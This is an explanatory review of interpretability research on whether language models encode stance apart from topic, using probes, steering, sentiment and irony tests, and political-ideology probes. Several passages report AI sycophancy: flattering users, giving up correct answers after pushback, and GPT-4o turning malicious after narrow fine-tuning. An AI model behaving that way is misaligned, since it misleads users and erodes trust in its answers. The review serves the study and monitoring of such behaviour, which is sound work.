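# Whether language models represent stance separately from subject matter

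## What stance is and how its separation from topic can be tested

Stance is the attitude a speaker or writer takes towards something, such as endorsing, criticising, mocking or agreeing. Topic, or subject matter, is what a text is about. Linguists have written about stance since at least the 1980s, and over the past decade computer scientists have built many programs that label it in tweets, debates and news articles. More recent work looks inside language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn to predict the next piece of a text and convert everything they process into long lists of numbers. The question is whether those numbers represent stance separately from topic. If they do, a developer could detect approval or objection without first working out what a text discusses, and could use this to notice when a chatbot is flattering its user. If they don't, a detector built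 on arguments about one subject may fail on the next, or may have been detecting the subject instead of the stance.

Two topics and two stances give four short texts:

| | Supportive | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| School vaccine rule | The vaccine rule keeps children out of hospital. | The vaccine rule takes a decision away from parents. |
| Congestion charge | The congestion charge has made the centre a pleasure to walk in. | The congestion charge hits people who cannot afford to live near their work. |

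A crossed design can be laid out as a grid with one row per topic and one column per stance. Every topic occurs equally often with every stance, so neither can be predicted from the other.

### Target and sentiment

A stance is an attitude towards a target, which the text need not mention. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, collected more than 4,000 tweets labelled for stance towards one of five targets, including atheism, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. About two-thirds of the abortion tweets contained neither the word "abortion" nor the usual names of the two camps. A tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate counts as opposition when the target is Donald Trump. Changing the target can also reverse the label, since a tweet in favour of legal abortion is against the pro-life movement.

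Sentiment is the positive or negative feeling a text expresses, and it is easy to mistake for stance. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, distinguishes the two by defining stance as how someone would answer a proposition. "I'm voting for Joe Biden" answers yes to the proposition that the speaker supports Biden, but the voter may be enthusiastic, or dejected and picking the least bad option. The sentence "It is a disgrace that the city waited ten years for a congestion charge" is furious but supports the charge. Aldayel and Magdy (2020), in *Stance Detection on Social Media*, cite a tweet that calls climate change the world's biggest terror threat. Its language is negative, but it supports the view that climate change is a real concern.

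Mohammad and colleagues found that sentiment helps predict stance but falls well short of determining it. They considered a hypothetical system that was given the correct sentiment label for every tweet and could choose, for each target, whether positive language meant favour or opposition. Its average F-score was 53.1 (the F-score balances missed cases against false alarms, and 100 is perfect). Always guessing the most common stance scored 40.1, and a simple classifier using sequences of words and letters scored 58.0.

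Aldayel and Magdy drew a stronger conclusion from the same collection. They found a Cramér's V of only 0.12 between sentiment and stance labels, where 0 means no association and 1 means a complete one, and took this as strong evidence of independence. But that figure pools all five targets, and positive language can go with support for one target and opposition to another. Most of the tweets about atheism used positive language, and most opposed atheism. For that target, predicting stance from perfect sentiment labels scored 65.8, compared with 42.1 for always guessing the most common stance. Sentiment and stance are different properties, but they are often correlated within a topic, so an experimenter who wants to tell them apart has to deliberately remove the correlation.

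### Whose stance

A single text can contain several people's stances. A newspaper report of a minister's attack on the congestion charge conveys the minister's criticism, but the reporter may support the charge. Some datasets do not separate these stances. Mohammad and colleagues told annotators to label a tweet as favourable if it quoted or retweeted somebody else's favourable stance and the tweeter's own view was unclear. A probe trained on such labels learns a mixture of the author's stance and the quoted speaker's. *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020) is more careful. It labels well-known activists and sceptics by their public positions, then checks whether the opinions that news outlets ascribe to them match. Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, add that a stance is generally a public statement,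 which may differ from the speaker's private attitude.

Conversation with a chatbot adds two more parties, the user and the model. Suppose a user complains that the congestion charge is unfair, pastes in an article that defends the charge and quotes a critic, and asks the model for its view. The user, the article's author, the quoted critic and the model each have a stance, and these may differ. A detector that finds "criticism" in this exchange could be responding to the user, the critic or the answer the model is about to give. In practice, the model's "own stance" usually means the answer it gives when nobody in the conversation has expressed a view.

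### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers, often several thousand long, that the model computes for one token at one layer. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer takes its input from a shared running activation called the residual stream and adds its output back to it.

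An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of axes. A direction is a line in that space along which some property, such as agreement, increases or decreases. The linear representation hypothesis is the hypothesis that models store high-level concepts as directions. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites evidence for it from concepts of space, time and truth.

The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means, which is the average activation of the supportive texts minus the average activation of the critical texts. Another way is to fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of activation values. The weights that best sort a set of labelled examples also form a direction. With either method, a new text's score is found by multiplying each of its activation values by the matching number in the direction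 and adding up the products.

Researchers often report the quality of such scores as AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means negative examples tend to score above positive ones.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that finds directions without labeled data. It learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers then name each direction based on the texts that activate it.

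None of these readings can show that the model uses what the probe finds. To test that, experimenters add a direction to the activations while the model runs (steering) or remove it (ablation), and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Three grades of separation

Stance can be separate from topic in several senses, some much harder to establish than others. The weakest is transfer, which means that a probe fitted on some topics works on others. Distinctness also requires the stance direction to differ from the directions for topic and for related attitudes such as sentiment. The most demanding is selective steering, where moving the activations along the stance direction changes only the stance, leaving the text's topic, facts and fluency unchanged.

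An invented model with three axes instead of thousands shows how topic, shared stance and topic-specific stance differ. In this example, A is the vaccine rule and B is the congestion charge. Axis 1 represents topic, with +3 for A and −3 for B. Axis 2 represents the stance that both topics share, with +1 for support and −1 for criticism. Axis 3 represents stance in a topic-specific way. Supportive texts have a value of +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and critical texts have the opposite signs.

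| | Supportive | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Topic A | (3, 1, 0.5) | (3, −1, −0.5) |
| Topic B | (−3, 1, −0.5) | (−3, −1, 0.5) |

Take the difference in means on A alone. The topic values cancel, which leaves the direction (0, 2, 1). Supportive texts on A then score 2.5 and critical ones −2.5, a gap of 5. On B the scores are 1.5 and −1.5, a gap of 3. The probe transfers, with a thinner margin. The direction from B alone would have been (0, 2, −1), and the cosine between the two is 0.6. (A cosine of 1 means that two directions coincide, 0 that they are at right angles, −1 that they are opposed.)

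If the topic-specific part is raised from 0.5 to 2, the direction from A becomes (0, 2, 4) and the one from B (0, 2, −4), with a cosine of −0.6. The probe fitted on A still classifies A perfectly, but on B supportive texts score −6 and critical ones +6, an AUROC of zero, even though the shared stance on axis 2 has not changed. Fitting on equal numbers of texts from both topics cancels the topic-specific parts and gives (0, 2, 0), a direction that separates supportive from critical texts by 4 on each topic.

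Something similar happens in real models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted truth probes on several kinds of statement. Most transferred well to the other kinds, but a probe fitted on statements from a model playing a dishonest person scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false claims. A single probe fitted on all the kinds together did well on every one. They interpret this as evidence that broadly shared directions coexist with narrow, domain-specific ones. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a probe for correct answers that scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on a second dataset, where a freshly fitted probe reached 0.99. The cosine between the two probes' directions had a magnitude of only 0.08, so they were nearly perpendicular rather than opposed, and the invented example is only a loose match. In both studies, poor transfer did not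 show that the information was missing.

### When stance and topic go together

The example so far has used balanced texts. Suppose instead that 80% of the supportive texts are about A and 80% of the critical ones are about B, with the topic-specific part back at 0.5. The supportive average is now (1.8, 1, 0.3) and the critical average is (−1.8, −1, 0.3). Their difference is (3.6, 2, 0), a direction that is mostly topic. Every text about A, even a critical one, scores higher than every text about B. The AUROC still looks good on the lopsided collection, at 0.96. On the four texts in equal numbers it drops to 0.75, and a cut-off at zero sorts only half of them correctly, no better than chance.

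In natural collections of text, stance is correlated with topic. In the training portion of the tweets that Mohammad and colleagues collected, 53.7% of those about climate change favoured the target and 3.8% opposed it, while 17.9% of those about atheism favoured the target and 59.3% opposed it. A program that identified only the topic would therefore do fairly well at predicting stance.

Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *CG-Probes*, encountered this problem in embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. They looked for medical urgency, psychological urgency and topic sensitivity in patients' queries about cancer. For the two urgency scales, they subtracted the embedding of a harmless query from that of an urgent one on the same topic where they could. The sensitivity scale had no matched pairs, and for 82% of its sensitive queries they subtracted the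 average embedding of all the administrative queries. Topic explained 81% of the variation in sensitivity scores, compared with 12% for medical urgency and 22% for psychological urgency. Some of that is legitimate, since sensitivity is by definition a property of the subject. But the sensitivity scale mainly separated clinical queries from administrative ones and was poor at the finer distinctions it was meant to make. The team attributes this to the way they built the pairs.

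If the 80% becomes 100%, "supportive" and "about A" become the same label, and no fitting method can separate them. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing. In the paper's experiment, a model learned to report a secret bit (a 0 or a 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On the ally trials, the true bit and the answer the task prescribes are identical, so a probe fitted there could be tracking either. That probe scored 0.006 when used as a truth probe on the rival trials, while a probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The mixed probe also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the labels, but it does show that the true bit could still be read from the activations.

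Because of these failures, tests need held-out topics, which are not used to fit the probe. A probe that only recognises the training topics gains nothing from doing so when all the test arguments are about a single new topic. In *Dive into the Chasm*, Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024) fitted linear probes on frozen language models to classify arguments on eight topics, such as gun control and nuclear energy, as pro, con or neutral. The average F-score fell by 11 points when the test topics differed from the training topics. For grammatical properties such as parts of speech, the same change lowered the score by about one point or less. Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters dropped from 66.8 to 44.2, slightly below the 45.9 of ALBERT, a model about a thousand times smaller, so the larger model's advantage was limited to familiar topics. These models are old, and the figures are weak evidence of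 what a current one represents, but the need for held-out topics does not depend on the model.

An average score across new topics can also hide a lot of variation. Reuver, Verberne and colleagues (2021), in *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?*, reproduced an earlier stance classifier and found that its performance on unseen topics varied with the topic, the stance and the combination of the two. A probe may, for example, identify support for cloning more reliably than opposition to it.

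### Why transfer does not show distinctness

The lopsided direction (3.6, 2, 0) also shows the limits of a transfer test. If a new topic C sits at 0 on the topic axis, supportive texts on C score 2 and critical ones score −2. The direction ranks them perfectly even though it is still mostly topic. Real texts also scatter along the topic axis, so the topic component lowers accuracy, but the drop can be small enough to miss.

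Attitudes related to stance, such as sentiment, are harder to exclude than topic. If the supportive texts are cheerful on every topic and the critical ones angry, a sentiment probe will pass every transfer test for stance. The test texts should therefore also include angry support and cheerful opposition. Chance is a poor baseline when simple cues can predict the answer. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave models conflicting instructions from a developer and a user, such as a demand for a structured data format and a demand for plain prose, and predicted from the activations which one the model would follow. Their best probe on Llama-3.1-8B was right 97% of the time, averaged over the two outcomes. A classifier given only a description of the prompt (the pair of demands, their style, and which demand came from whom) was right 80% of the time.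 The activations therefore added 17 percentage points, whereas a comparison with chance would have suggested 47.

Measuring angles between directions is not a reliable way to test whether stance is distinct from topic, because there is seldom a single stance direction to measure from. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) compared difference in means with a fitted probe on simple film reviews and found a cosine of 0.99 between the two directions. For the instruction conflicts, Balp-Straffon and colleagues found an average of 0.07 between the same two methods. This is probably because the film reviews varied in little except sentiment, whereas the conflicts differed in many ways, so more directions could separate the same examples.

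Another weakness of plain cosines is that they weight all directions equally, including those in which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues found that nearly all the variation in their 8,192-dimensional activations lay in fewer than 100 dimensions. When they weighted the cosine by how much the data vary, it accounted for 98% of the differences in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. A low plain cosine between stance and sentiment is therefore weak evidence that a model represents them separately.

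### Why distinctness does not show control

A model may represent something along a clean, distinct direction without using that direction to determine its behavior. On a subset of four instruction conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer in 13.2% of cases. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this only to 15.6%, while steering along the average of four probes, one for each conflict, raised it to 53.0%.

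*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) looked for a direction for capitulation, which is giving up a correct answer after the user pushes back. It compared cases in which the model held firm with cases in which it gave in on the same question, so subject matter could not explain the result. In Qwen2.5-7B the direction had an AUROC of 0.778, and removing it cut the rate of capitulation by 4.8 percentage points, or about a quarter. In Llama-3.1-8B a direction with an AUROC of 0.710 also passed the paper's threshold, but removing it had no detectable effect. Removing a weaker direction from the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B also had no detectable effect, although the margin of error includes an effect as large as the 7B model's.

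A broader direction is not always more effective for steering a model. When Ying and colleagues steered with directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers, while the shared direction made it slightly worse. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a direction from a probe for correct answers or from related training. All seven changed the output, but none consistently improved it on new questions, though the evaluations were small.

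A test of selective steering also has to check that nothing besides stance changed. At one setting used by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 98.3% of all responses were repetition loops. The rate at which the model followed the developer seemed to double at that setting, to 27.6%, but an automatic label of "followed the developer" is meaningless on broken text. Steering can also change the topic. In the invented model, adding (3.6, 2, 0) to a critical text about the congestion charge moves it from (−3, −1, 0.5) to (0.6, 1, 0.5). The criticism becomes support, but the text also crosses to the vaccine side of the topic axis, and an experimenter who scored only stance would miss this and record a success.

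## Sentiment and irony

Researchers have applied most of the tests described above to sentiment, from fitting a direction to removing it from a running model. The 2023 film-review study by Tigges and colleagues used GPT-2 and Pythia models with at most 2.8 billion parameters. Those models are tiny by current standards, but later work on emotion and irony uses much the same methods.

### One direction for positive and negative

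The study began with short reviews built from a template. The reviewer called a film "incredible" and "enjoyed" it, or called it "horrible" and "hated" it, and the team recorded the activation at the adjective. Five methods of fitting a direction gave similar results in the first layer of GPT-2 small, with cosines between 0.73 and 0.99. Two of the five ignored the labels, and one of these sorted the activations into two clusters and took the line between their centres, which ran from negative to positive.

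The directions also tracked sentiment in ordinary web text. GPT-4's labels matched 78% to 89% of the most extreme token readings, depending on the fitting method. In 27 examples of negation, such as "Don't doubt it", the reading at the negated word started with the word's usual sentiment but had changed sign by the tenth layer in 78% to 100% of cases. The directions therefore reflect more than whether a word is usually positive or negative.

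The team tested whether the model uses the direction by pairing positive and negative texts and swapping only the part of the activation along it. In Pythia-1.4b, swapping along a direction optimised for this purpose reversed the model's prediction on every template review and on 53.5% of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real one-sentence film reviews. The direction from an ordinary linear probe reversed 86.4% of the template predictions but only 16.8% of the Treebank ones. A random direction reversed almost none.

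Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues also removed the direction altogether. In the published version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), they report that this lowered accuracy on the real reviews from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, a loss of 18 of those 50 points, or 36%.

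Tigges and colleagues propose that models gather the sentiment of a clause at names, certain nouns and even punctuation marks such as commas, which have no sentiment of their own, and read it from there later. In the template reviews, some attention heads (components that move information between tokens) copied sentiment to the last mention of the word "movie", and others read it from there when the model produced its answer. The published version reports the same pattern in the Gemma, Qwen and StableLM models.

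### Why valence is not yet stance

Valence is psychologists' term for the scale from negative to positive. In a film review, valence nearly determines the stance, because the review has one author, one target and little content besides opinion. A direction could pass all of these tests without containing any information about the target.

With other subjects, sentiment and stance can differ. The furious sentence in favour of the congestion charge should give a negative reading at "disgrace" and perhaps at the full stop too. Subject matter also has valence. The web passages that Tigges and colleagues use to illustrate the sentiment direction include phrases about cancer, migraine and remission. A leaflet in favour of cancer screening would be full of such words, and a valence probe might score it as more negative than a cheerful attack on screening.

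One of their tasks comes closer to stance. Carl hates parties and Jack loves them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the model has to predict whether Jack feels excited or nervous. The model must therefore distinguish two people's attitudes to the same thing. It could do this with a single valence direction by storing sentiment at each person's name, because the position would show whose attitude it was. A model could likewise attach valence to a target by storing it at the noun that names the target. If so, a stance would consist of both a direction and a position, and a probe that averages activations over a whole text would lose the position.

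### Whose emotion

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied how a much more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, tracks different people's emotions. They had the model write 12 short stories for every combination of 100 topics and 171 emotions, such as "calm" or "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the directions along which emotionally neutral text varies most.

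The model's 171 emotion vectors differed most along the axis of valence. This axis correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, but accounted for only 26% of the variation. Another axis accounted for 15% and roughly matched arousal, which separates outrage from nostalgia.

To separate the speakers, the team used dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. They computed vectors for the human's emotion on the human's turns and on the assistant's turns, and did the same for the assistant's emotion. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were very similar whether the speaker was the human or the assistant, and so were those for the listener's emotion. But the speaker's vectors were nearly at right angles to the listener's. The pattern persisted when "Person 1" and "Person 2" replaced the human and the assistant.

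The high cosines within each group make it unlikely that noisy estimates produced the low cosines between groups. Without them, the low cosines would be weak evidence, for the reasons given earlier. Claude seems to represent the current speaker's emotion separately from the other party's. It does not seem to have separate directions for the user's emotion and its own, so anyone who wants to read the assistant's attitude has to track whose turn it is. The listener's vectors also seem to include how the speaker might react to the listener, so they don't reflect only the listener's feelings.

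The readings are also local in that they follow the emotion relevant to the words at hand, and may contain little information about one that a character feels but is not currently showing. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to find a lasting record by fitting a probe on dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or did not mention an emotion. It identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But on natural documents, the passages that scored highest had little discernible emotional content, so the probe had probably learned quirks of the dialogues. Instead of keeping a lasting record, the model may look back at earlier tokens when a character's emotion becomes relevant.

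Another experiment examined the model's own attitude to specific targets. The team asked Claude to choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities and ranked the activities with Elo scores, as used in chess. An activity's score correlated at 0.71 with the strength of the "blissful" vector on the words for that activity, and at −0.74 with the strength of the "hostile" vector. Adding the "blissful" vector only to the words for half of the activities raised their scores by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. The same vector could therefore favour either option, depending on where the team added it. This fits the idea that position helps link an evaluation to its target, though it does not show that the model normally makes the link that way.

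### Warmth and sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. Steering Claude towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, Claude politely suggested coincidence and proposed a test. With "loving" added, it called the ability a gift and advised the user to paint more hopeful scenes. With "loving" subtracted, it rejected the claim more bluntly.

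The steering was not selective, because agreement and tone moved together. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" made the model harsher, but the effect on sycophancy varied with the strength of the steering, so negative emotion does not simply produce disagreement.

Warmth is an even less specific sign of agreement. Sofroniew and colleagues examined eight prompts in which the user's mood differed from the mood the researchers expected in Claude's reply. The "loving" vector's activation rose at the start of Claude's turn in all eight, including some where Claude went on to warn the user, for example about putting their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency or ignoring chest pains. A monitor that treated a high "loving" score as a sign of agreement would have flagged these warnings too. The experiment did not look for a separate direction for agreement, so it does not rule one out.

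### A sarcasm test with a missing control

A sarcastic speaker says something positive and means something negative. *Emo-H2A* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a valence reading follows the words or the attitude behind them. The aim was to control a robot's face from a language model's activations while the model is still producing its reply, and to have the face respond to more than cheerful or gloomy vocabulary.

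The valence axis comes from the table of weights that a model uses to turn its final activation into scores for possible next tokens. It is the average of the rows for 50 words that people rate as very positive, minus the average for 50 very negative ones. So, apart from rescaling, a reading on this axis is the average score the model gives the positive words as its next token, minus the average score for the negative ones.

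The test used 200 triplets drawn from a collection of intended sarcasm. Each item had a sentence of context followed by a quotation. The sarcastic item paired a bad situation with a positive quotation, the sincere item paired a good situation with the same quotation, and the literal item paired the original bad situation with a negative quotation. The invented examples below follow this plan, and the last row adds a control that the experiment lacked.

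| Item | Text | Words | Situation | Speaker's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | Ana came home to find that burglars had emptied her flat. "What a perfect evening," she said. | + | − | − |
| Sincere | Ana came home from dinner with old friends. "What a perfect evening," she said. | + | + | + |
| Literal negative | Ana came home to find that burglars had emptied her flat. "What a horrible evening," she said. | − | − | − |
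| Missing control | Burglars were emptying Ana's flat while she had dinner with old friends. "What a perfect evening," she said. | + | − | + |

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, valence at the end of the text was 0.19 lower for sarcastic items than for sincere ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. At the main positive word of the quotation, such as "well", it was 0.22 lower. Llama-3.2-3B showed similar drops of 0.20 and 0.16, respectively. The words were the same in both conditions, so they cannot explain the difference. Sarcastic and literal negative items used different words, but 81.5% of the pairs had valence readings within 0.15 of each other. This also suggests that the readings do not depend on wording alone, although 0.15 is a loose criterion when the main effect is only 0.19.

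Liu and colleagues conclude that the reading reflects the situation and not fixed associations with words, and the data support this. They also describe the shift as what one would expect from verbal irony, but the design cannot test that claim. In all three kinds of item, the speaker's attitude has the same sign as the situation, which is the perfect aliasing that Jayabahu described. A model that detected the sarcasm and a model that detected only the burglary would both give low readings for the sarcastic and literal items and a high one for the sincere item.

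The missing control, in which Ana is sincerely happy in a bad situation she does not know about, would separate these explanations. If her remark scored as high as the sincere one, irony would account for the drop. If it scored as low as the sarcastic one, the situation alone would account for it. A score in between would show how much of the 0.19 drop was due to each. Mock insults on happy occasions, where negative words express affection, would test the opposite case.

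The situation probably matters a good deal. The axis measures which words the model is likely to produce next, so a burglary could lower the reading by making gloomy words more likely, whatever Ana thinks. The study of Claude also contains two tests that resemble the missing control. In one, a user says that married life has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. The "happy" reading in late layers was lower after "hard", although nothing in the message is sarcastic. The difference was small over most of the shared words and much larger at the start of Claude's reply.

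In the other test, which is closer still, a user reports feeling great after taking a painkiller, and only the dose changes, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. At the dangerous dose, the "terrified" reading rose in late layers on the user's cheerful words. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute this to the model's assessment of the situation, since the user expresses no fear. A sincere positive remark in a bad situation can therefore produce a negative reading. Claude is a different model with differently constructed vectors, so these results cannot show how much of the 0.19 drop comes from the situation, but they make it risky to attribute the drop to irony.

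### Rhetorical questions

Rhetorical questions also express a stance without stating it. "Who would ever agree with this?" is worded as a request for information but serves as criticism. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish rhetorical questions from genuine ones, mainly in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, using 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit. The better probes reached an AUROC of 0.8 to 0.9 when trained and tested on the same collection. They still reached about 0.7 to 0.8 when trained on one collection and tested on the other.

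These probes transfer by the usual standard. Yao and colleagues then asked whether a transferred probe picks out the same questions as a probe fitted on the target collection. They took the 20% of questions that each probe ranked as most rhetorical, and divided the number of questions on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was often below 0.2. At 0.2, two lists of 100 questions share 33, and two random lists would score 0.11. The lists of least rhetorical questions overlapped more, at about 0.3 to 0.4. The cosine between the directions from the two collections was typically 0.2 to 0.4. They conclude that several directions capture different aspects of rhetorical questions.

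The overlap figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Two probes could separate rhetorical from genuine questions perfectly but order the questions within each class at random. On the Reddit collection, where 63% of the questions are rhetorical, their lists would overlap by about 0.19 at the top and 0.37 at the bottom. These values are close to the reported ones, so a low overlap at the top need not mean that the probes detect different things. On the Twitter collection, where 47% are rhetorical, the same calculation gives 0.27 and 0.23, so class balance cannot explain why the top lists there agreed less than the bottom ones.

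In one layer of Qwen3-32B, the Reddit direction ranked first a long passage on human self-importance that argues through a series of questions. The Twitter direction ranked first a paragraph of legal advice that ends with a joke about drinking, which the Reddit direction ranked 230th. The Twitter direction ranked second a set of genuine questions about visiting rights for children. It seems to respond to the form of a question, whereas the Reddit direction responds more to the surrounding argument.

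Some of what transfers between the collections may also be length, since both directions ranked long passages higher. The top 3% of Reddit paragraphs averaged 151 tokens under the Reddit direction and 116 under the Twitter direction, compared with 58.5 for the whole collection.

Yao and colleagues also steered Qwen3-32B by adding the Twitter direction as it wrote follow-up questions. GPT-5.1 rated the resulting questions as more rhetorical, at around 7 out of 10 in several layers with strong steering. The ratings measured only how rhetorical a question was, not whether its topic or the side it took had changed.

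### Steering towards irony

Steering has had less success with irony, and very little with sarcasm. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction found in one language can change what a model writes in another, using six languages and four models. They found each language's irony direction by subtracting the average activation of literal sentences from that of ironic ones, and did the same for sarcasm, metaphor and idiom where they had data. They then added one of these directions while a model continued a plain image caption, and another language model judged whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech.

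Across pairs of languages, steering raised the share of ironic continuations from 2.6% to 7.7% and the share of sarcastic ones from 1.3% to 2.3%. Sarcasm increased significantly in 10 of 48 comparisons and decreased significantly in 2. Metaphor rose by 17.2 percentage points.

The literal sentences, however, were also image captions, while the English examples of irony came from tweets. Subtracting the captions from the tweets therefore captures irony along with every other difference between the two. Tweets contain opinions, complaints and slang, and they cover subjects that seldom appear in photographs. A direction that includes these differences could make a continuation more opinionated or conversational, and some of the results would then count as ironic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their directions may reflect genre, register and wording as well as the intended figure of speech.

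A further check addressed this confound directly by replacing the captions with literal examples from the same sources as the figurative ones. With steering done within each language, the average gain for irony in Qwen3-8B rose from 2.3 to 13.5 points, so the captions had apparently weakened the irony direction in this model rather than created its effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gain for irony was close to zero with either baseline (−0.2 and 0.3 points), and the gain for sarcasm never exceeded 0.3 points in either model. The confound therefore does not explain the irony result in Qwen3-8B, but the result may not extend to other models.

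Another check suggests that much of the overall effect is not specific to the figure of speech. For English and Chinese, the team averaged directions for the intended figure from other languages, and separately averaged directions for the remaining figures. Across all four figures of speech combined, the matching average raised the success rate by 9.2 points and the mismatched one by 6.7. All the directions used captions as their baseline, so the shared part could reflect figurative language in general or just a difference from captions.

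A stricter design would use pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The team did this for metaphor, pairing sentences such as "His words were daggers to her heart" with a plain statement that the words hurt. Directions from 50 pairs per language still raised the share of metaphors by 34 to 53 points. The team did not run such a test for irony. It would need pairs such as "What a perfect evening" and "What a horrible evening", both said after the burglary, so that only the way the speaker expresses the same attitude changes. A direction from such pairs would also pick up the sentiment of the words, so the set would need sincere praise and sincere complaint to balance it.

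Gentle steering does not explain the weak results for sarcasm. In a small English test on Qwen3-8B, increasing the steering strength by half left the rate of sarcasm at zero and made 72% of the scored outputs largely incoherent. The model may still represent sarcasm, since there is little to mock in a caption about a kitchen or a baseball player, and the prompt was only a request for a continuation.

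In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) came across sarcasm while studying why GPT-4o began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions after further training on wrong advice in a single field, such as car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million directions to find which had become more active after the training. The direction that most strongly controlled the malicious answers represented what they call a toxic persona, and their overview diagram labels another persona direction "sarcastic". Models trained on blatantly wrong advice, such as never to see a doctor, were also more likely to give satirical or absurd answers.

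A link between bad advice and sarcasm is plausible, since a sarcastic adviser does not mean the advice. Some lie-detection probes also respond to sarcasm, perhaps for a similar reason. But the steering experiments measured malicious answers and did not test whether the "sarcastic" direction distinguishes mocking praise from sincere praise of the same thing.

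## Political position across issues

A chatbot that favours gun control, higher taxes and legal abortion might have one liberal stance that covers all three issues or three separate stances that happen to agree, and its answers cannot show which. Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) point out in *Beyond the Surface* that simple changes to a prompt can often alter a model's political answers, which leaves it unclear whether a coherent ideology lies behind them. In terms of the earlier three-axis example, the question is how much of a political stance lies on the axis that all topics share and how much is specific to each.

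### A direction fitted on lawmakers' names

*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) provides the main evidence for a single left-right direction. The researchers prompted three open chat models with about 7 billion parameters each (Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna). Each prompt asked for a statement by one of 552 US politicians, who were the members of the 2019–2021 Congress plus the president, and started the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". The researchers recorded the activations before the model wrote any of the statement.

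Kim and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from voting records. Lawmakers who often vote together get similar scores, on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The researchers fitted a separate probe to each of a model's 1,024 attention heads, using half of the politicians, and tested it on the other half. The best head in each model ranked the politicians with a correlation of about 0.85, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no relation. Averaging the 32 best heads raised this to between 0.86 and 0.89. Probes fitted on shuffled scores reached about 0.15. Non-linear probes, which are more flexible, did hardly any better than linear ones.

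The same probes, without refitting, also predicted the slant of 400 American news outlets. The prompt was now "[outlet] reported that", and politically balanced panels had rated each outlet's slant. The predictions correlated with these ratings at 0.80 for Llama-2, 0.76 for Mistral and 0.72 for Vicuna. For 411 political parties from other countries, Llama-2's correlation fell to 0.53. It was above 0.84 for New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but negative for some other countries.

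### How much a name gives away

These prompts contain no political text. A probe could do well by reading information the model has stored about a named person, such as their party, without detecting the stance of a text.

Party would explain much of the result. Congress in those years was close to having two parties of equal size that did not overlap on the scale. With exactly that split, a probe that recognised everyone's party but ordered the members of each party at random would have a rank correlation of 0.75. To reach 0.87, it would also need a correlation of about 0.5 within each party.

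Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tested the objection by asking models only to reverse the letters of each politician's name. Probes fitted on these activations reached correlations of 0.77 in Llama-2, 0.68 in Llama-3.1 and 0.69 in Qwen-2.5, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 for the same models with the original political prompt. Most of the correlation therefore remains when the model is not preparing a political statement, and the remaining correlation is about what party alone would give.

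The political prompt may still add something, because the heads that predicted best with it only partly overlapped with those that predicted best in the letter-reversal task. But the two prompts also differ in wording and task, so the difference in heads is not necessarily due to politics.

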